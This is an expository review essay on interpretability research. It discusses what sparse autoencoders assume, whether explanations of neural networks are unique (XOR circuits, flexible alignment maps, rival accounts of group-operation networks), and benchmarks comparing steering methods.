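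Better evidence for the ring came from how the transformer arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and looked for a circle. The true order around the ring fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the comparison transformers it did not stand out. The circle accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages. The experiment extends the theory to realistic text, but the hidden process was still invented by a researcher.

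Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tackled the harder problem of finding beliefs in an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing the process in advance. He grouped the features from a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Thirteen groups looked promising. If a group represents a belief, the position within the triangle should help predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the thirteen passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

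Only one of the five also gave a good result when Levinson steered the model towards different corners. Its corners seem to stand for text in the first, second and third person, although one of them was hard to identify even in unaltered text. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary. He used the theory to decide what kind of shape to look for, but worked out what the shapes might represent only by examining the model.

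The work on months suggests a more modest way round the objection. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues needed only one regularity in how often words appear together, which they could measure by counting, rather than a description of the process that generates English. A theorist might be able to explain many other features from similar counts without a full theory of language. It is unclear how far this can go, because counts of word pairs leave out grammar and most of what a sentence means.

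Simon and colleagues agree with the objection. They say the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they list the theory of data as an open problem. They also suggest that if networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, studying networks may be a way to discover that structure. A theory of language found this way could help researchers predict what the next network will learn, but it would have come from looking inside earlier ones.

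## Does examining the model first remove prior assumptions?

Theorists who try to predict what a network will learn have to state their assumptions, because their calculations depend on them. Model-first researchers start from the trained network's activations, but they also need assumptions, because activations are only lists of numbers and a researcher has to decide what to look for in them. The philosopher Karl Popper made the same point about science in general by telling students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, to which they responded by asking what he wanted them to observe.

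Philosophers call an observation theory-laden if it depends on assumptions the observer already holds. In 2023 the philosopher Mel Andrews criticised the "theory-free ideal", the hope that machine learning can take scientists from data to results without such assumptions. Someone still has to choose the data, the measurements and the kind of model to fit. The same objection applies to studying the resulting networks.

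Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour starting with the model, but they largely accept the objection. They compare features to subatomic particles, which nobody sees directly and researchers must posit before they can look for them. They also note that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on one particular view of what a feature is.

Circuit studies also depend on prior choices. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, they usually begin with a task that people have defined. The researcher's choice of prompts to compare also limits what the study can find.

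SAEs are a harder test of the objection, because they find features without anyone supplying a task or a list of concepts.

### What a sparse autoencoder takes for granted

An SAE rebuilds a list of activations $h$ as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions of length 1 and $z$ lists their strengths. In the simplest design, training minimises the average of

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

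The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The first part assumes that features are linear directions, because the SAE can only rebuild activations by adding fixed directions, each multiplied by its strength. The second part assumes that only a few features are active at once. An SAE normally has many more directions than there are neurons, so without this assumption it could rebuild the same activations in endless ways.

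Suppose a network represents colour with one neuron and shape with another, and a red triangle gives them the values 3 and 4. An SAE with one direction for each neuron rebuilds these values perfectly, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. An SAE with the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ also rebuilds them perfectly, since $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, but its penalty is only $5\lambda$. If red triangles are common enough, training can favour a "red triangle" feature even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

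### Why some assumption is necessary

We can't fix this by removing the assumptions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to recover, without labels, the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the size and brightness of a shape in a picture. They proved that no such method can work on every dataset unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

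Suppose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two mixtures of them:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent, with the same distribution as size and brightness. They can describe any set of pictures that size and brightness can, and equally well, although changing the size alone changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$. Someone with only the pictures can't tell which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, normal or not.

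A sparsity penalty can distinguish the original factors from their mixtures. If each factor is usually zero and the two are rarely active together, a typical example might be $z = (1, 0)$, which has a penalty of $\lambda$. The mixtures for the same example are $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, so minimising the penalty selects the original factors. Assuming sparsity therefore makes an answer possible, but the answer is right only if the network's features are sparse.

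Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have enough structure for a well-chosen assumption to work. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. None of the six methods was an SAE, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to SAEs in *Position*. They point out that a set of features can be interpretable without being the only possible set.

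### Each design finds what it assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what different SAE designs assume about how a network arranges its concepts. The last design in the table is their own.

| Design | How it decides which features are active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative strengths to zero | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
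| JumpReLU | Uses a learned threshold for each feature | The same |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ strongest features | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Measures distance from learned example points | Concepts are far apart |

They tested the designs on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored each feature from 0 to 1, where 1 means it was active for every point in a cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

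In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small $k$ worked for all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues built these clusters to break the designs' assumptions, so the failures aren't surprising. But they found similar differences in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where SpaDE's best features matched the parts of speech perfectly but those of ReLU and JumpReLU did not. They recommend choosing a design to suit the way the network arranges its concepts, which is hard to do if you are using the SAE to discover that arrangement.

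An SAE can also fail when its assumptions are true. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. This made the features linear and sparse, and the researchers gave each SAE the right number of features and level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK found 43% of the true directions, while the other three found only 7% to 9%, mostly common ones.

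### Good scores from random networks

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs indirectly. In one popular test, a second language model reads text that activates a feature and describes the feature. The feature scores highly if this description can be used to predict where else the feature will be active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this test on networks that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed the trained models new random numbers in place of each token, so that a repeated word was represented by different numbers each time.

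A language model described 100 features from each SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A random network can do well on this test because it still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "the", and "the word 'the'" is an accurate description of it. But most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. SAEs can evidently pick up something the network has learned, but a high average score for the descriptions doesn't show that they have.

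Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network trained and restricted what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with directions that started at random and could move only a little. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

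- They accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%.
- Their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90.
- They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether researchers can edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the restricted SAEs were only partly random. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, each direction of length 1 could include a part of length 0.6 that training was free to choose. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the SAEs accounted for only 58% of the variation and scored about 0.6 on editing facts. But even these SAEs matched normal ones on a test of whether a single feature can identify something about a text, such as its language or topic. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, one will often fit by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their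 results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found the network's own features, training it again from different random weights should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that it often doesn't. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, and matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two directions used to detect the feature and between the two used to rebuild the activations.

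Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all the others. Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty described above agreed more than TopK ones, so the instability depends partly on the design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

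In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is more encouraging than the earlier figures, though some of the difference may be because their SAEs were smaller and they compared only the directions used to rebuild activations. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never.

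Removing some of the stable features harmed the reconstruction more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of the space of possible activations, and the SAEs differed mainly in how they divided that region.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest why this might happen. If a network represents a concept along a curve, many sets of directions can describe it equally well. An SAE could cover a circle with four directions pointing north, south, east and west, or with four pointing halfway between them, and the seed might determine which. On this view, different seeds produce different features partly because the SAE's first assumption, that each feature is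 a single direction, is wrong for some concepts.

### Can the model overturn the assumption?

Model-first researchers can reply that an assumption may guide a search without determining what it finds. SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature lies along a single line and that activations are sums of a few such features. In the best example of this reply, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find evidence against the first of these claims.

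They reasoned that an SAE would need many similar directions to describe a two-dimensional feature. So they grouped an SAE's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. A shape counted as a true two-dimensional feature only if it could not be split into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle passes because its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other. Out of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure, and each contained a circle with the days, months or years in order.

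They then tested whether models use these circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions like "Two days from Monday is" and, at the token "Monday", replaced the position on the circle with that of another day. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations at that token.

Examining the model overturned one assumption but left the others in place. The circles are strong evidence against the claim that every feature lies along a line, but not against the second claim, which Engels and colleagues keep in a modified form that allows features to have several dimensions. A circle also lies in a flat plane, so the feature is still linear in a broader sense.

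Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers. One might have expected it to move around the circle instead, because small networks do modular addition by rotation. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. The model may still get the starting month from the circle, which would explain why changing the circle changes the answer. The researchers found this partly by using distributed alignment search, a concept-first method.

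In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a given day shifts the activations towards the day before, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts for phrases like "very rainy". Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute), while an equally large change in another direction moved it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

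These cases show that the reply is partly right, because researchers can start with a wrong assumption and discover from the network that it is wrong. But the circles were easier to discover than many mistakes would be. The SAE had rebuilt the activations well, so its directions together preserved the circle, and anyone who grouped them could see it. In the red triangle example there is no such clue, because both SAEs rebuild the activations perfectly. Researchers would have to suspect that colour and shape were separate and test this by changing one without the other.

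Researchers also need some idea of what else the network might be doing. Engels and colleagues knew about circles from the small networks that do modular addition, and they say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable multi-dimensional features. There may be few of them, or the others may have shapes nobody has thought to look for.

SAE users still assume less than someone who trains a probe, because they assume what form features take but not which concepts the network has. For example, an SAE found features for days of the week without anyone specifying that concept beforehand. But people, or language models trained on human text, have to name the features afterwards, and a feature that fits no familiar concept is likely to get a poor or misleading description.

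## Does looking inside single out one explanation?

All researchers start from assumptions, but they can still test the explanations they find. If the accepted tests always ruled out all but one explanation, it would matter much less whether that explanation came from the network or from a textbook. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine a single value for it. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests. They searched for incompatible explanations in networks small enough to check almost every candidate, and nearly always found some.

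### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried to explain the network using both model-first and concept-first approaches.

For the circuit-first approach, they listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. In each of these, they tried to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) or OR (1 if at least one is). A reading of a circuit counted if the gates matched the neurons' activations and each gate followed from the ones before it. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

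One neuron can be two different gates, depending on where we draw the line between "low" and "high" activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A gate has only two values, so we have to group these three activations into low and high. The neuron is an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. In a second XOR network, one circuit had 24 readings. In half of them, the first neuron was NAND (the opposite of AND) and the second was NOR (the opposite of OR), and in the other half the two gates were swapped.

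For the algorithm-first approach, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each one's variables. They required perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), meaning the network and the algorithm agreed after every swap. Both algorithms had mappings that met this requirement, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

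So neither approach guarantees a single explanation. A model-first researcher who finds a working circuit can't assume that it is the only one, or that it has only one interpretation. Even if a concept-first researcher's algorithm passes every swap, another algorithm might pass too.

Some of the variety is superficial, though. In the second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas that the researchers tried had perfect mappings. Two of them were

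- not (A and B), and also (A or B)
- not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

Two of the four formulas are equivalent by a standard rule of logic, and their mappings use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two add a redundant step. In all four, the network combines an "and" with an "or", and the formulas differ mainly in which neuron supplies the "or". The swaps also always put the "and" at the same neuron, which seems to count against half of the 24 circuit readings. Interventions may therefore rule out some candidates that survive weaker tests.

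It is also unusually easy for many different explanations to fit these networks, because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Large models perform a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number further, but they also have far more spare neurons, which might increase it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

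Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of working circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training on real images didn't remove the problem either. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These experiments show that passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one, so anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to say why. The experiments can't establish how many explanations a language model has.

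### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to correspond to particular neurons, whereas distributed alignment search also allows directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between activations and variables can take any reversible form. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five conditions:

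- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave one spare in every layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

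The theorem covers swaps that use values from other inputs, which are the ones researchers normally make.

To see why it holds, take a network that adds three numbers and the hypothesis that it first computes $S = a + b$. The input $(1, 2, 3)$ produces activations that no other input produces, so a flexible enough map can use them to look up $S = 3$, even if the network never computes $S$. When a researcher changes $S$ from 3 to 9, the map has to turn the result back into activations. It can pick ones that make the network answer 12, and the third condition ensures that such activations exist. The network then seems to follow the algorithm, but only because the map looked up $S$ and picked activations that produce the right answer.

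A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and the "John and Mary" task, in which the model must name the person who receives something. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The maps were reversible neural networks, trained on a million swaps.

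These maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. The 410-million-weight model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Linear maps, which can only use directions, did much worse at first and improved roughly in line with the model. They came close to a perfect score only once it was fully trained.

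The maps had passed a test on new sentences, but those sentences reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested them on names they had never seen, the flexible map failed on the random model and still scored perfectly on the trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. The result is therefore much less alarming in practice, because a demanding enough test on new inputs distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

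Looking inside a trained network doesn't settle which map to use. In another experiment, a small network took four items and computed whether the first pair and the last pair had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed to become much harder to find in the third layer, but with flexible maps they could be found in every layer. The choice of map changed the conclusion about where the same network holds these variables.

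Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the maps to directions assumes that the network stores its variables along directions, so we may miss any it stores differently. But without the restriction, a perfect score can be meaningless. They advise deciding case by case. They share the intuition that the linear maps captured something real in the language model, but say they can't justify it formally. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never resolved it.

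They also found that a flexible map can still fail. For the four-item task, they tested an odd algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step, and even the flexible map scored only about 50%. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but the one they trained was probably too small to represent it.

### The dispute over group operations

In these experiments, researchers generated most of the candidates in order to find conflicts. In another case, researchers disagreed without intending to.

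A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into an element of the set. One element must change nothing, each element must have an opposite that undoes it, and how we bracket a longer combination must not affect the result. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives the example of the whole numbers under addition, where 0 changes nothing and −3 undoes 3. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group, so the networks that add by rotation were learning a group operation. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a more complicated group. For this group, a network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

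Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied such networks in 2023 and concluded that they multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each rearrangement $x$ so that combining rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network computes $\rho(x)\rho(y)$ and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big),$$

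where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $z$ is right, the product is the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice a cosine, so this generalises the Clock algorithm.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that it works by elimination. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a coset, a set such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3. The neuron is inactive when the combined rearrangement belongs to its set. When it is active, it raises the scores of answers outside the set. With enough neurons, only the right answer has its score raised by every active one.

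Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't fully explain how the neurons combine. The matrix account leaves the multiplication itself unexplained. The coset account doesn't constrain the weights enough. Under it, a neuron could be silent on its own set and also on many inputs outside it, and a network of such neurons would perform badly.

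Their own account starts from the observation that the matrices only ever shuffle a small set of vectors. For rearrangements of five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Part of the network then scores each possible answer $z$ as

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b \cdot \rho(g)\,b'\big)\,\max\big(0,\ a \cdot (b - b')\big), \qquad g = x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}.$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ each run through the five vectors, $a$ is a fixed vector, and $g$ is the rearrangement that undoes $x$ on one side of $z$ and $y$ on the other. If $z$ is right, $g$ changes nothing, so the first bracket is $b \cdot b'$. For vectors of length 1, this is 1 if $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector and $-\tfrac14$ if they differ. The $\max$ term weights each pair and is zero when the two vectors are the same. The right answer's score therefore gains a quarter of every pair's weight and loses nothing. For a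 wrong answer, $\rho(g)$ moves some vectors onto others, so some pairs normally subtract their full weight instead of adding a quarter of it.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy without running every input. They built an idealised network that followed the account exactly and calculated by how much the right answer would outscore the others. They also calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must get the input right.

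They did this for 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, and they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. Their own account guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as checking every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the account, for example by having no neuron for some of the pairs.

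A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues allow that theirs may have made the proof too pessimistic. But they also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the account, this time on a network for which they knew it was wrong. The results still favoured the coset account. Passing an intervention test may therefore be weak evidence for an explanation, even though failing one can be decisive.

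*Evaluating Explanations* uses this dispute as its main example of two explanations that look valid but contradict each other. The mechanisms conflict, since multiplying matrices isn't the same as eliminating sets, but the observations behind them are compatible. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both the matrix property and the coset property exactly when they come from one of these shuffled sets of vectors, so each earlier team had found part of the same structure. The new account also explained why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had been a puzzle in the first paper. The common kind shuffles five vectors and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair, while the rare kind shuffles ten and needs 100.

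This case is more encouraging than XOR because closer study replaced two rival explanations with a better one, but about half of the networks still have no verified explanation.

### Choosing among explanations that pass

If several explanations pass the tests, one response is to keep them all. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to let people predict or control the network. On this view, two explanations that make the same predictions are equally good, and there is no further question about which is right.

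Explanations can agree on every input someone has tried and disagree on the next one. Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail at the goal. For example, the flexible maps made perfect predictions on the random model for familiar names but failed on new ones. Those predictions would be enough for someone who only cared about the familiar names, but people usually want to know how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested.

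A second response is to prefer the shortest explanation. Gauderis and colleagues write the cost of describing a network's behaviour $B$ with an explanation $E$ as

$$L(B) = L(E) + L(B \mid E),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. The first term is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network really does. They set a limit on the error and choose the shortest explanation within it. The limit applies to each part of the network that the explanation describes, so a short formula that only gets the final output right doesn't qualify.

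This would remove the XOR formulas with a redundant step. It wouldn't choose between the two readings that exchange NAND and NOR, because they are equally long. Méloux and colleagues also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra component. Length also depends on the reader, since $n(n+1)/2$ is a short description only for someone who knows algebra. Gauderis and colleagues accept that it does, and propose rearranging the network's own parts into a simpler form that computes the same thing, then measuring the complexity of those parts instead.

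Measuring an explanation's length might also help with flexible maps, if we count the map as part of the explanation. A map that contains a huge lookup table would then make the explanation very long. Some researchers have tried a version of this for probes, but it didn't settle the debate about them.

*Evaluating Explanations* takes a broader approach and collects a dozen or so virtues from the philosophy of science. It gives most importance to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that nobody had when they came up with it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. The paper defines this as being at a local maximum of

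$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. An explanation that can absorb any awkward result with one more exception does badly by this standard.

The unified account of group operations does well by these criteria. It explains both earlier teams' findings and why networks tend to learn certain matrices. But the virtues can conflict, and the paper doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for another. Even simplicity has several definitions (the number of parts, the length of the description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it), and they can rank explanations differently. The paper rates compact proofs above circuits and sparse autoencoders for taking the virtues into account. Louis Jaburi co-wrote both this paper and the one that applied compact proofs to groups. Nobody yet knows how to scale compact proofs to large models.

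Joshi and colleagues would rather limit what researchers claim. They distinguish evidence that two things go together, evidence about what happens on average when we change one of them, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose changing some activations makes a model refuse more requests. This supports the claim that the change affects refusals under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might have the same effect. They describe saying "the circuit" when the experiment has found "a circuit" as a jump from existence to uniqueness.

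In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, researchers judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supports. The figure is rough because it depends on how the researchers interpreted words like "encodes", which some writers may use out of habit.

They suggest reporting the whole class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, together with the tests that define the class. New tests can split the class, just as a magnet can show which of two iron filings is magnetised when they look and weigh the same. How finely we need to split it depends on the purpose. Finding the right group of directions may be enough to steer a model, but editing a single fact may require the exact direction.

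Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing one. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the two networks' activations differ by more than the variants' activations do. On the "John and Mary" task, the average score was 0.73 within one family of language models and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the two families, Pythia and GPT-2. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the families solve the task differently.

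If the method is reliable, someone could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that matches it. But they would still need to explain the small one, and might find several explanations for it. Using the method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and for these language models Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier circuit studies.

### Is there still one true explanation?

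Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that every network contains a unique "ur-explanation" of its own behaviour. The experiments don't directly contradict this, because there might be one true explanation that current tests are too weak to pick out. The group networks show that better tests and closer study can rule out some candidate explanations.

For some of the conflicts, though, it is hard to see what a better test would find. If a neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, someone who knows those values and what later neurons do with them knows everything relevant. Calling the neuron either an AND gate or an OR gate leaves out some of that information. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

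A network carries out exactly one sequence of arithmetic on a given input, so there is one true trace of what it does. Researchers care whether there is also exactly one correct summary that is short enough to understand. Having a single trace doesn't imply this, because we can summarise the same trace in different ways.

Non-uniqueness also weakens the no-miracles argument for trusting an explanation that passes its tests, because that argument works only if wrong explanations usually fail. In the earlier example, 1% of proposed explanations were right, and passing the test raised an explanation's chance of being right to about 8%. If wrong explanations passed as often as right ones, as they might with an unrestricted map, that chance would stay at 1%.

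## Which approach does better on the same task?

If several explanations of a network can pass the same tests, researchers need another way to compare model-first and concept-first work. One option is to give both the same task and see which does it better. Most of these comparisons use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the model-first method, because they learn features without labels. The concept-first methods are probes, steering vectors and alignment search, which all need someone to choose a concept. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers know at the start which concept they want.

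### Steering towards a known concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. For the methods that need labels, they built 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

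In the detection test, each method scored passages for how strongly they contained a concept. A method's result is the probability that it scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall mark is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 1.5 for marks of 2, 2 and 1, but 0 if any mark is 0.

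| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to do both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
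| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

SAE features chosen by their descriptions did badly on both tests, even though the concepts came from those descriptions. The very simple method of subtracting one average from another did better on both. But on average, no method that changes activations came close to prompting. Wu and colleagues think poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' results, because the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

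Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates it, but amplifying the feature may do something else. For example, one feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little had no useful effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Amplifying a feature for hair in a later layer made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

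Arad and colleagues therefore gave each feature an output score, which measures how far amplifying it promotes the words associated with it. Dropping features with low scores raised the steering result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, close to LoRA's 0.602, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These figures slightly overstate the gains. The unfiltered results were already well above the 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*, so part of the improvement over *AxBench* must come from other differences in the set-up. The filter also removes the dropped features' concepts from the average, while LoRA's average covers all 500 concepts.

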